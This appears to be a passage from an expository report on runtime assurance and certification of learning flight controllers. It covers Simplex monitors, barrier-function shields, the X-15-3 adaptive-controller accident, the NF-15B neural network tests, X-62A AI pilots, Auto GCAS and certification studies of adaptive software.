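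The approach also assumes that the system starts inside the recovery region. The untrusted software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the backup, a condition Sha calls protection. The seL4 core used in HACMS provides this kind of separation. The monitor, the switch and the backup must also be free of serious errors, and advocates of Simplex rely on simple switching logic and preplanned maneuvers to make this provable. Finally, the specification's list of allowed states must exclude every unacceptable outcome. A specification that covers only height would allow a pull-up that avoids the ground but overstresses the wings.

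### Finding the recovery region

The diving aircraft's recovery region has a one-line formula because the aircraft's state is only two numbers. A real aircraft's state includes its speed, attitude, rotation and position, and its recovery region is usually too complicated to write down.

One general method for finding the recoverable states divides the state space into a grid and works backward from the unsafe states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Clark and colleagues reported in 2013 that engineers had used a leading software package for this method mostly on systems with two to four continuous variables. A Lyapunov function for the backup controller gives a recoverable region with less computation. The function's value can't increase while the backup is in control, so if every state below a given value is allowed, all of those states are recoverable.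 This region is often much smaller than the full set of recoverable states, in which case the monitor intervenes more often than it needs to.

The alternative is to calculate the escape during flight. For each proposed command, the monitor predicts the next state and simulates the backup from there for a fixed number of steps. The command passes if every simulated state is allowed and the last one lies in a *backup set*, a small set of states where the vehicle can remain safely. This could mean a car standing still in a safe place, an airplane flying a holding circle or a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit. Engineers then have to prove only that the backup set is safe, and the simulation extends the guarantee to a much larger region.

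This method also works better when the environment changes, because the monitor can simulate with updated numbers instead of waiting for engineers to recompute the region. The simulation becomes less accurate as the escape gets longer. The computer also checks only separate points along the route, so the vehicle could in principle break a limit between them unless the engineers add a margin.

### Monitors at every level

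In the 2013 Air Force study, Clark and colleagues examined what it would take to turn these ideas into a practical system for autonomous vehicles. They divided the problem into four parts: how to calculate safe bounds, how to check them in real time, how to guarantee that the switch happens on time, and how to design and simulate the whole system. They found useful research on each part but no common framework that engineers could implement.

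Some of the obstacles were ordinary computing problems. The monitor uses processing time to extract data from a running program. Collecting too much data can slow the system enough to delay the switch, while collecting too little can cause the monitor to miss a violation. The study also lists what engineers would need to model, including the vehicle, the backup controller, the computer's timing, the sensor noise and the untrusted controller itself, at least in simplified form. Runtime assurance therefore replaces a very difficult proof about the learner with a large amount of easier modeling. Collins later drew on the study for its taxiing aircraft.

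An autonomous aircraft makes decisions at several levels. A mission planner assigns tasks, a flight management system chooses waypoints, a guidance system turns the waypoints into commands, and an inner control loop moves the control surfaces. Schierman's *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* assumes that any of these levels may contain software that nobody can certify, so each needs its own monitor.

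Schierman's monitors check *assume-guarantee contracts*, which state what a component will do if certain conditions hold. The inner loop might guarantee to keep the aircraft stable and follow commands within a stated error, assuming guidance sends only commands within certain limits. Guidance might then guarantee to stay within 50 meters of the planned path, assuming the inner loop meets its contract. Engineers can verify each component against its own contract and combine the results without analyzing the whole aircraft at once. But if the inner loop fails, guidance loses the basis for its guarantee, and so does every level that depends on guidance.

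The contracts also need different mathematical languages. Inner-loop contracts put numerical bounds on errors, whereas a mission planner's contract may need temporal logic. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) pairs a temporal logic contract with a backup controller, combining the written specifications of runtime verification with the rescue maneuver of Simplex. The 2019 method turns the specification into a finite-state machine, much like the plans of Gordon's agents. The monitor uses this machine to search the vehicle's predicted path for a *bad prefix*, a sequence of events that breaks the specification no matter what follows, and triggers the backup if it finds one. The method works for "never" rules but not for open-ended "eventually" rules, because a rover that hasn't transmitted yet could always do so later.

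Clark, Richards and colleagues brought the framework to an aerospace journal in *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems* (2020). By then the approach had an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, and the Air Force had fielded a system of this type on fighters for avoiding ground collisions.

### Barrier functions and shields

Simplex leaves the untrusted controller alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A filter based on a *barrier function* intervenes earlier and more gently. The function *h* measures how much margin remains before the system leaves the safe region, and the filter permits only commands that satisfy

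*h*′ ≥ −α*h*

where *h*′ is the rate of change of *h* and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it can't fall below zero.

For a robot that can set its speed *v* toward a wall at distance *d*, *h* = *d* and *h*′ = −*v*, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ α*d*. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter allows up to 5 meters per second at a distance of 10 meters and up to 1 meter per second at 2 meters. It would pass a request for 3 meters per second unchanged at 10 meters but reduce it to 1 meter per second at 2 meters. When the controller commands several motors, the filter searches for the permitted combination of commands closest to the one requested.

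The changes are smooth, so the system doesn't flip rapidly back and forth as an unlatched switch can. The calculation takes more computing power, though, and fails if no available command satisfies the condition. A heavy vehicle that can't change speed instantly needs a different *h* that includes its stopping distance.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that lets anyone submit code over the internet to control its small robots. The staff can't verify every program, so they treat them all as untrusted and use barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding.

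In reinforcement learning, researchers often call a runtime assurance filter a *shield*. A shield can remove unsafe actions from the learner's options before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterward. This lets the learner experiment without wrecking the robot it controls.

### Failures in use

Every safety margin causes some needless switches to the backup, and how many users will accept depends on the task. An elevator door should reopen if there is any chance that someone is in the way, because a needless reopening causes at worst a short wait. A fighter pilot in the middle of an attack has much more to lose from an unnecessary pull-up. Frequent switching can also defeat the purpose of using an adaptive controller, and Clark and colleagues note that the bounds have to leave it enough room to adapt.

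Bad sensor data can make the backup a hazard. After a navigation failure, the backup could use a wrong estimate of which way is up, roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Designers add checks for missing signals and implausible values, but these won't catch a plausible altimeter reading that is 20 meters too high. If the monitor and the learner use the same sensor, they are also likely to make the same mistake. Collins reduced this risk by giving its monitors position data from sources other than the network's camera.

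Some vehicles have no permanently safe state to retreat to. A car can usually stop, but an airplane can circle only until it runs out of fuel. A backup that avoids one danger may lead into another. Hobbs and colleagues discuss an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. One modular design, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, handles the most urgent danger first, so it would avoid the ground and might then cross the boundary. A single system that handles both dangers together could search for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

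Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller can do the whole job, because the additional hardware and software can fail, require their own certification evidence and give attackers more to target. They also write that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the untrusted controller rather than remove the need for it.

### Learners that come to depend on the filter

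The theorem does not cover how training behind a filter affects a learner. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 reinforcement learning agents to study this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). Hobbs was one of the researchers, and the Department of Defense supported the work.

The agents learned to balance a pendulum or to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. To dock, the spacecraft had to come within 20 meters of its target at no more than 0.2 meters per second. It also had to obey a speed limit that became stricter as it approached. The researchers varied the learning algorithm, the type of filter and how the agents learned about the filter's interventions. For each combination, they trained ten agents with different random starting points, then tested every agent with the filter on and with it off.

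The results below are for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a filter that simulated the backup during the run.

| Task | Penalty for triggering the filter in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking, two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking, three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking, three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

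Agents trained in either of these ways succeeded every time on the pendulum, with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, partly because of chance differences between training runs, and that a penalty makes dependence less likely.

The way the researchers recorded the training data helps explain this. When the filter replaced an unsafe command, the agent's record still paired its own command with the safe outcome the backup produced. Without a penalty, the agent had no sign that its command was bad. Recording the backup's command instead was worse for PPO. Pendulum agents trained that way scored 851 out of 1,000 with the filter. Without it, they scored 307 and broke the safety limit after an average of 65 of the 200 time steps.

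Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. Agents trained with a different filter, which used a safe region defined in advance, and without a penalty docked in two dimensions 85 percent of the time with the filter and 83 percent without it. But without the filter they violated the speed limits about 155 times per run, in runs that averaged 230 steps. Agents trained with both the filter and a penalty docked 89 percent of the time without the filter and committed about one violation per run. Agents trained with no filter but with a penalty for violations also committed about one per run, although they docked only 68 percent of the time. In these experiments, agents learned safe behavior more from penalties than from the filter.

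The evidence comes from three small simulations. The other algorithm, SAC, almost never learned to dock in two dimensions with this filter, so its results provide little evidence about dependence. If the filter stays on permanently, a dependent agent is safe as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. But if a sensor fails or the model is wrong, the filter may not protect the vehicle from an agent that never learned to act safely without it.

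Other designers rely on the filter deliberately. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, with the filter always on as a minimum safeguard. Removing the filter and its penalty shortened the interval between commands from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a quadcopter. Long intervals were the goal, so the filter and penalty together improved performance as well as safety, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. In another test, the agent learned only the commands, with a fixed waiting time. On the pendulum, the filter then overrode the agent on 80.6 percent of steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller with fixed gains.

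## Flight tests, one fatal accident and a service record

On November 15, 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke apart in a dive over California, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Of the three X-15s that NASA and the Air Force flew, only this one, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only accident to kill the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive controller.

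Research on adaptive control declined because of the X-15 crash, according to Burken and Larson's 2009 NASA slides, *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*. The caption of an Edwards Air Force Base photo, *X-15 in flight*, attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller." The controller did produce the forces that destroyed the aircraft, but several other failures had already put the plane into a spin at 230,000 feet.

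### A gain held at the edge of instability

The X-15-3's controller, Honeywell's MH-96, compared the aircraft's pitch and roll rates with those of a reference model and multiplied the difference by a gain. The rule for changing the gain was older than the Lyapunov proofs and much simpler. The controller raised the gain until the control surfaces began a small, steady oscillation, which engineers call a *limit cycle*, and then kept that oscillation below a preset size. In the reconstruction by Dydek and colleagues, the controller calculates

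*y* = |*d*| − *k*

where *d* is the part of the control signal that oscillates at about half a cycle per second, and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain falls when *y* is positive and rises when it is negative.

With this rule, engineers didn't need precise aerodynamic data, and the controller didn't need to measure the air around it. In thin air, where the tail surfaces had little effect, the gain rose automatically. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews all 65 flights with the MH-96. It rates the X-15-3 above the two aircraft with conventional controllers for flights out of the atmosphere, mainly because the MH-96 damped the aircraft's motion earlier during reentry. The controller also worked despite changes to the airframe. On some flights, one side of the tail carried half an inch of experimental coating, with no effect on handling.

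The staff also found that the gain often strayed from its intended value. Electrical noise and heavy use of the control stick could resemble an oscillation, so the controller lowered the gain when the pilot needed it. During reentry the gain tended to stay too high. Play in the mechanical linkage absorbed small movements, so the controller detected no oscillation and kept the gain at its maximum while the thickening air made the tail surfaces much more effective.

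The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and they could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. The mechanism that later destroyed the aircraft had already appeared on two flights before the accident. On both, the pitch controls used up all the available movement, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. Large signals had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose further.

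### The last flight of the X-15-3

The plan for November 15 was to climb to about 250,000 feet and run a full schedule of experiments, including measuring the solar spectrum and collecting micrometeorites. A probe on the right wingtip would also measure the shock wave around the aircraft. The probe's motor was an ordinary commercial part that had flown on an X-15 at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested it for thin air. According to NASA (2015), a high-voltage component inside the motor began to arc in the thin air and sent electrical disturbances into the flight systems.

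Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstructed what followed.

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The X-15-3 drops from a B-52 at 45,000 feet |
| 1:00 | The probe's motor starts arcing at about 90,000 feet |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for a computer and the instruments |
| 1:27 | Adams switches the main attitude display to a special precision mode |
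| 1:33 to 1:53 | During a planned wing-rocking maneuver, the aircraft banks too far and its nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:19 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:58 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air |
| 3:46 | The arcing stops |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
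| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a violent limit cycle |
| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

The ground team had some signs of trouble. Data from the aircraft became erratic at the one-minute mark, and during the wing-rocking maneuver one team member reported that Adams was having a control problem. But the control room had no display of the aircraft's heading. Thirty-six seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller described the X-15 as "a little bit high" but in "real good shape."

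Engineers had never worked out how to recover an X-15 from a spin, but Adams came out of his at 118,000 feet, perhaps helped by the aircraft's natural stability. At that height he still had a good chance of rolling upright, pulling out of the dive and landing. Then the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth at their maximum speed, and the MH-96 did not reduce its gain as the air thickened. Near 65,000 feet the aircraft was experiencing more than 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

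### Separating the controller from the other causes

NASA and the Air Force investigated the accident for two months. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, the accident board attributed the drift in heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and added to Adams's workload, and that the adaptive controller had then caused the breakup. The board's two main recommendations, a heading display for the control room and medical screening of pilots for vertigo, did not address the controller.

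Barshi and colleagues put less of the blame on Adams. They traced the accident to managers who hadn't required tests of experimental equipment under flight conditions. They also criticized the attitude display, which used the same instrument in two modes. Adams's control movements suggest he was reading it in its usual mode while it was in the other. They found no evidence that disorientation had affected the climb or the experimental maneuvers, and concluded that the flight could very likely have been saved if the ground team had called it off when the malfunctions appeared.

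The MH-96 didn't start this emergency, but it may have made the early part worse, because electrical noise could lower its gain and the X-15-3 switched on its steering rockets based on that gain. It did more harm after the spin, when its limit cycle took away a real chance of recovery. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle by switching the MH-96 off before taking manual control, as the procedure required. That is a lot to ask of a pilot with failing instruments, and they consider it a design fault that a controller failure could interfere with manual flying.

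Engineers had known about the limit cycles and thought they were harmless. Jeb Orr of Draper Laboratory, who worked on the reanalysis, explains in NASA's 2015 account that the team studied the cycles with describing functions, an approximate method that predates modern computers. Orr warns that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how a modern adaptive controller would have performed. In a 2008 version of the work, they simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They had no flight recordings from the accident, so they reconstructed the order of events from published accounts. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface.

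The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the gain of its MH-96 controller began to cycle. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. When Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on a Lyapunov proof, the aircraft completed the maneuver. They concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

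The simulation doesn't support such a broad claim. The 80 percent loss is a guess about what the arcing did, and the new controller's equations include a term for that kind of loss. The design also accounts for limits on how far the tail surfaces can move, while NASA's 1971 report emphasizes the limit on how fast they moved. A better controller might well have prevented the final oscillation, but it wouldn't have given Adams a clearer display or alerted the ground team to the drift.

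NASA later used the MH-96's basic idea in a more restricted form. The controller for its Space Launch System rocket is fixed except for an adaptive part, which makes it respond more strongly when the tracking error is large and less strongly when it detects unwanted oscillation. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated a rocket launch.

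### A neural network in an F-15

NASA's F-15 project went through two designs. The first estimated how the aircraft's aerodynamics had changed and used the estimates to retune the controller. The second, which NASA evaluated in flight in early 2006, adapted directly to the tracking error without trying to identify what had gone wrong (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*).

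A conventional controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to work out the commands, and three small networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. The pitch network had only seven adjustable weights. Each weight *W* changed according to the rule

*W*′ = −*G*(*UB* + *L*|*U*|*W*)

where *U* is the error signal, *B* is the input that the weight multiplies, *G* sets the speed of learning and *L* sets the strength of the final term. That term is e-modification, the form of leakage that grows with the error. The engineers also capped the weights and used dead zones, so that the networks ignored any error less than 20 percent above those seen in moderately aggressive maneuvers in the simulator. The F-15 therefore flew with practical versions of several repairs that control theorists had developed after Rohrs's counterexample.

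Even with these repairs, the team had no proof that the system was stable. Burken and Larson report that the team tried Lyapunov methods, but the result was inconclusive. The networks also ran on a single research computer with no duplicate, so the engineers had to assume that its output could jump to an extreme value at any time. The team could still fly the networks because the main flight computers, which had four redundant channels, limited what the networks could do.

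The team limited the sudden motion that a fault could cause to 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways. No maneuver could exceed 80 percent of the aircraft's structural load limit. A *floating limiter* enforced the limits on motion by keeping a narrow window around each network's current command. The command could change at any speed inside the window. When it reached the edge, the window followed slowly and a timer started. If the command stayed at the edge too long, or reached a fixed outer limit, the flight computers faded out the networks over one second and returned to the conventional controller. Another monitor estimated the loads at 40 places on the airframe and could also disconnect the networks.

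This was a form of runtime assurance, with the conventional controller as the backup. The floating limiter disconnected the networks 14 times.

The engineers simulated two kinds of failure. For a jammed control surface, they froze the left half of the tailplane at its normal position, or two or four degrees away from it. Pulling the stick back then produced only half the usual pitching force and rolled the aircraft. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the failure, and then with the failure and the networks on. The networks generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the pilots tended to get into *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which each correction arrives late and makes the next swing worse. Formation flying requires small, quick corrections, so a controller that encourages such oscillation is hard to call a success, even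 if it follows the reference model better in pitch.

To simulate a loss of stability, engineers applied a multiplier to how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of the airflow. A multiplier of 1 left the response normal. In simulator tests, Gupta, Guenther and colleagues found that the network noticeably reduced the jolt from this failure when the multiplier was negative, but made almost no difference at the largest positive setting.

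In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth measured the stability margins in flight. This failure weakened the control loop, so the relevant gain margin is how far the loop's gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. The measurements below are for flights without the network, and the gain margins are converted from decibels to percentages.

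| Canard multiplier | Fall in gain that would cause instability | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 46% | 47° |
| −1.00 | 30% | 41° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 28° |
| −1.50 | 18% | 17° |
| −1.75 | 7% | 12° |

With the network on, the aircraft had larger margins and followed the reference model more closely. When Bosworth wrote, pilots had tested the network only as far as a multiplier of −1.5 and still planned to try flying in formation and tracking another aircraft with this failure.

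Bosworth also found that the network's weights didn't settle as long as the pilot kept maneuvering. The network had no measurement of its own stability margin and stopped learning once the error was small enough, so any increase in the margin was a side effect. A certification authority would therefore have no guarantee that the aircraft would have as much margin after the next maneuver as it had after the last.

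The tests are good evidence that a learning controller can help a piloted aircraft cope with some sudden failures, and that it can also introduce new handling problems. They are weaker evidence about real damage, because the engineers chose each failure in advance and worked up to the larger ones gradually, and the airframe was intact.

Other adaptive controllers flew without a crew. In December 1998, Boeing and the Air Force made two flights with adaptive software on the X-36, a small, remotely piloted version of a tailless fighter. Boeing later tested adaptive autopilots on guided bombs. A bomb flies only once and briefly, so slow parameter drift is much less of a concern than on an airliner.

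### Learned pilots in the X-62A

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program applied machine learning to the pilot's decisions instead of the inner control loop. It used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 the Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that AI agents from DARPA's program and from one of the laboratory's own programs performed advanced fighter maneuvers in 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. Trimble reports in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that four companies supplied agents for DARPA's part. In 2023 the aircraft flew what FLYING describes as the first dogfights between an AI and a human pilot in real aircraft.

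These agents learned in simulation and, unlike the F-15's networks, did not keep learning in flight. Engineers updated the software between flights instead, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Conventional certification would have taken far longer than the gaps between those flights.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the military had historically prohibited machine learning in such a role because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A provided that control, since they could disconnect the AI without its cooperation. They never had to during the dogfights.

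The safety pilots were both the monitor and the backup controller, so the team could fly a new version of an agent without first proving it safe. But nobody has proved a recovery region for a human pilot. In a close dogfight, a pilot has to notice a bad maneuver, decide that it is bad and take over while the two aircraft approach each other at high speed. Dogfights in which no safety pilot had to take over don't test how well this would work.

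More recent flights have given the agents harder inputs and different tasks. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that students at the Air Force Test Pilot School had flown agents trained to evade missiles on the X-62A. The company counted more than 100 test points (separate planned trials), according to The Aviationist (2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two further test programs that the school ran in April 2026, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS. In HAVE HEAT, agents steered the aircraft toward airborne targets using live data from an infrared sensor. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports a total of 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. Live sensor data contain noise and gaps that a simulation may leave out, so these flights tested the agents under conditions that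 earlier flights could avoid.

### What a few dozen flights can show about rare failures

Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of a catastrophic failure, and the flights are independent. The chance of completing *n* flights without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95 percent level, comes from setting that chance to 5 percent:

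(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Flights without a catastrophic failure | Failure rate that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty-one successful flights are compatible with losing more than one aircraft in every eight flights. Nobody thinks the X-62A was that dangerous, but that judgment rests on engineering analysis, simulation and the safety pilots, and very little on the number of flights. Even if the true failure rate were 1 percent, which would be intolerable for an airline, there would be an 81 percent chance of completing all 21 flights without a failure.

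The X-15-3 flew 64 times before the flight that destroyed it. With one loss in 65 flights, the estimated loss rate is about 1.5 percent per flight, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 8.3 percent.

The evidence is usually weaker than this calculation implies. If engineers rewrite the software after a flight, that flight tested a program that no longer exists. The X-15-3 had also never flown to high altitude with the wingtip probe running, so no earlier flight had tested the hazard that started the accident.

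Small test programs are much better at finding frequent problems than rare ones. Fourteen disconnections on the F-15 gave engineers plenty to study, and a tendency toward pilot-induced oscillation can show up in a handful of flights. Minor incidents can also reveal the mechanism of a rare accident before it happens. The X-15-3 briefly lost roll control twice in 64 flights, a rate of about 3 percent, and a team that had counted those incidents instead of crashes would have had good reason to redesign the gain control.

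### A fleet record for a system that doesn't learn

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a monitor with a backup controller that the Air Force has used on F-16s since 2014. Its software does not learn. The computer repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to lose the last chance to avoid the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The switching rule is much like the one for the diving aircraft in the discussion of runtime assurance, except that the untrusted controller is a human pilot.

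The designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that sometimes caused crashes or kept interrupting low-level attacks would be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. The order also settles conflicts between the requirements. If the navigation data look unreliable, the system should not intervene, even though the aircraft may be about to hit the ground.

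That choice guarantees some misses. The system can't be relied on when its position data are bad or the obstacle isn't on its map, and it may not help an aircraft too badly damaged to complete the recovery. *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems* (Hook, Clark and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that Auto GCAS might prevent as many as 98 percent of the crashes in which a military pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which would still leave at least one in 50.

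The requirements for Auto GCAS are unusually concrete. The Air Force Research Laboratory's 2016 poster *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* reports that engineers applied standard patterns for formal requirements to 90 percent of them. This was possible because "avoid the ground" refers to measurable quantities such as height, speed and the shape of the terrain.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving at least ten pilots and ten aircraft. Over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive until the system pulled it up. Investigators have to judge whether a pilot would have recovered without help, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

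The saves are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they can't confirm the 98 percent estimate. If the system had succeeded in ten out of ten emergencies, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent by the same reasoning as before, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Confirming 98 percent would take 149 consecutive successes in emergencies, and any crash the system failed to prevent would have to count as a failure.

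The service record is far more informative about the first two requirements. Every routine flight tests whether the system pulls up when it shouldn't, and hundreds of F-16s have carried it for years. Those flights can be pooled as evidence because aircraft with the same software version follow the same rules. If each aircraft's controller had learned from its own flights, the fleet would soon have hundreds of slightly different controllers, and a safe year with one would be weaker evidence about the rest.

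## What certification studies concluded about learning in flight

A certification authority has to decide whether to approve a fleet before the fleet has a flight record. From 2002 onward, the Air Force, NASA and the FAA paid engineers to work out what other evidence might justify approval. They broadly agreed that tests alone would not be enough, but differed on how to write requirements for a controller that learns and how far a proof could replace the missing tests.

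### What the Air Force expected testing to cost

Lockheed Martin won the contract for the first study, VVIACS, on August 9, 2002, for $999,957, according to the U.S. Air Force's contract notice, *Validation and Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems (VVAICS)* (2002). Tallant, Bose and colleagues (2005) described the study's plan and preliminary results in *Validation & Verification of Intelligent and Adaptive Control Systems*. They examined what it would take to certify military aircraft with unconventional requirements, software and hardware. They expected such designs to severely strain existing methods, and argued that the military's ability to adopt them would depend on affordable verification.

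Storm's slides on CerTA FCS, the program that followed, give some of the forecasts behind that view. Testing already took more than a third of development costs, and the slides forecast that testing hours on future military programs would triple. Putting one of the new control systems on a single vehicle would raise development costs by about 50 percent and double the cost of verification and validation. If verification and validation make up a third of development costs, doubling them accounts for about two-thirds of that increase. The new system would also add about 50 percent to the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the delivery date. However, these were a contractor's forecasts, and they covered advanced control systems in general, including ones that don't learn.

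Jaw, Van and colleagues (2008) worked through the case of an unmanned aircraft that refuels in midair without human control in *Model-based Approach to Validation and Verification of Flight Critical Software*, another project for the Air Force. They recommended using the same physical model for design, implementation and testing, and paying particular attention to its accuracy. This avoids duplicated work, but an error in the shared model can also affect the tests that should catch it.

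Werner Dahm, then the Air Force's chief scientist, brought the problem to a wider audience in 2010 with *Technology Horizons*, a plan for the service's research over the next two decades. His working groups on air, space and cyber operations judged that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but that only fairly low levels of autonomy could be certified because verification and validation methods were lacking. This was expert opinion about where to spend research money and was not based on any new experiment.

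### Writing requirements for a learner

In 2008, Jacklin of NASA listed certification gaps by comparing DO-178B with the techniques then available. The gaps concern requirements, verification methods and how engineers develop adaptive software.

Engineers can require an ordinary controller to have a certain gain margin and phase margin, but Jacklin found that the requirements for an adaptive controller were often known only in outline. Even basic questions were unsettled, such as whether the controller should always be active or only when the pilot turns it on. The answer affects how strictly a certification authority treats the software, because the authority may accept a device as a pilot's aid if the pilot activates it. Jacklin's example is a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from a bank of 75 degrees and a pitch of 50 degrees. Regulators certified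 the button as part of the autopilot, which is a pilot's tool, rather than as an automatic adaptive controller.

It is also hard to specify what the controller should learn. Suppose a network multiplies the readings of two sensors by weights and adds the results. If the sensors always agree because they sit on the same wing, weights of 1 and 3 give the same output as weights of 2 and 2. No single pair is right, so a tester can't require the network to find a particular one. This is common because real networks often have more adjustable numbers than the aircraft has independent ways to move.

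Some software developers thought the difficulty was exaggerated. At a NASA and FAA conference in 2005, V. Santhanam asked whether adaptive flight software could meet DO-178B's strictest level, and pointed out that such software isn't random. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools for the Certification*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues accepted that it isn't random, but thought the real problem was to show that learning is stable, repeatable and fast enough. A learner controlling an aircraft may have only a few seconds to become useful, and they knew of no general method that guarantees a result within a given time without assumptions about the starting conditions and the vehicle.

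Other developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B. Jacklin replied that a developer can produce all the required documents, but that DO-178B has no measure of whether the plans in them are good enough. The FAA decides that with a designated engineering representative, an engineer it authorizes to review designs on its behalf. They would have little basis for a decision if no adaptive controller had been approved before. On this account, the barrier is partly a lack of precedent, which rewording the standard wouldn't fix.

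The FAA's study was more hopeful. NASA's Langley Research Center reviewed the field for it, and Honeywell then analyzed the certification standards. Wilkinson and colleagues decided that adaptive systems were too varied to assess as a group, so they worked with one example, a flight controller that calculates new parameter values on board but applies them only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a warning from the aircraft's health monitoring system. They left out evolutionary algorithms and self-modifying code, which seemed too hard to model. They also left out gain scheduling, which standard methods can handle, and systems that engineers train beforehand and then freeze.

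They proposed five safety objectives for this controller and techniques for meeting each one.

| Objective | Some of the proposed techniques |
|---|---|
| The learning is stable and converges | Lyapunov proofs, with stated limits on the learned values and the time allowed |
| It remains so in flight | Monitors that detect a broken assumption or a loss of stability, and a planned recovery |
| The learner controls the aircraft only when it should | Rules for engaging and disengaging it |
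| Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt | A gradual fade between controllers |
| It doesn't learn from noise or drift away from a good solution | Dead zones, and updates only when the aircraft is moving enough to provide information |

Several of these techniques had already flown on NASA's F-15. The objectives also show how engineers can write testable requirements without knowing what the controller will learn. Engineers can't specify the gain it should reach after an unforeseen failure, but they can specify the range the gain must stay in, how quickly the error must shrink, and what happens if either requirement isn't met.

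This does not guarantee that the list of requirements is complete. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Honeywell's report on its part of the work, treats requirements as the main problem in assuring adaptive software. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no known rule engineers can rely on to determine when they have written enough of them. Their analysis of DO-178C was incomplete because they ran out of money before they could determine whether some objectives posed special difficulties. Even so, they concluded that certification would need no major change to the regulations.

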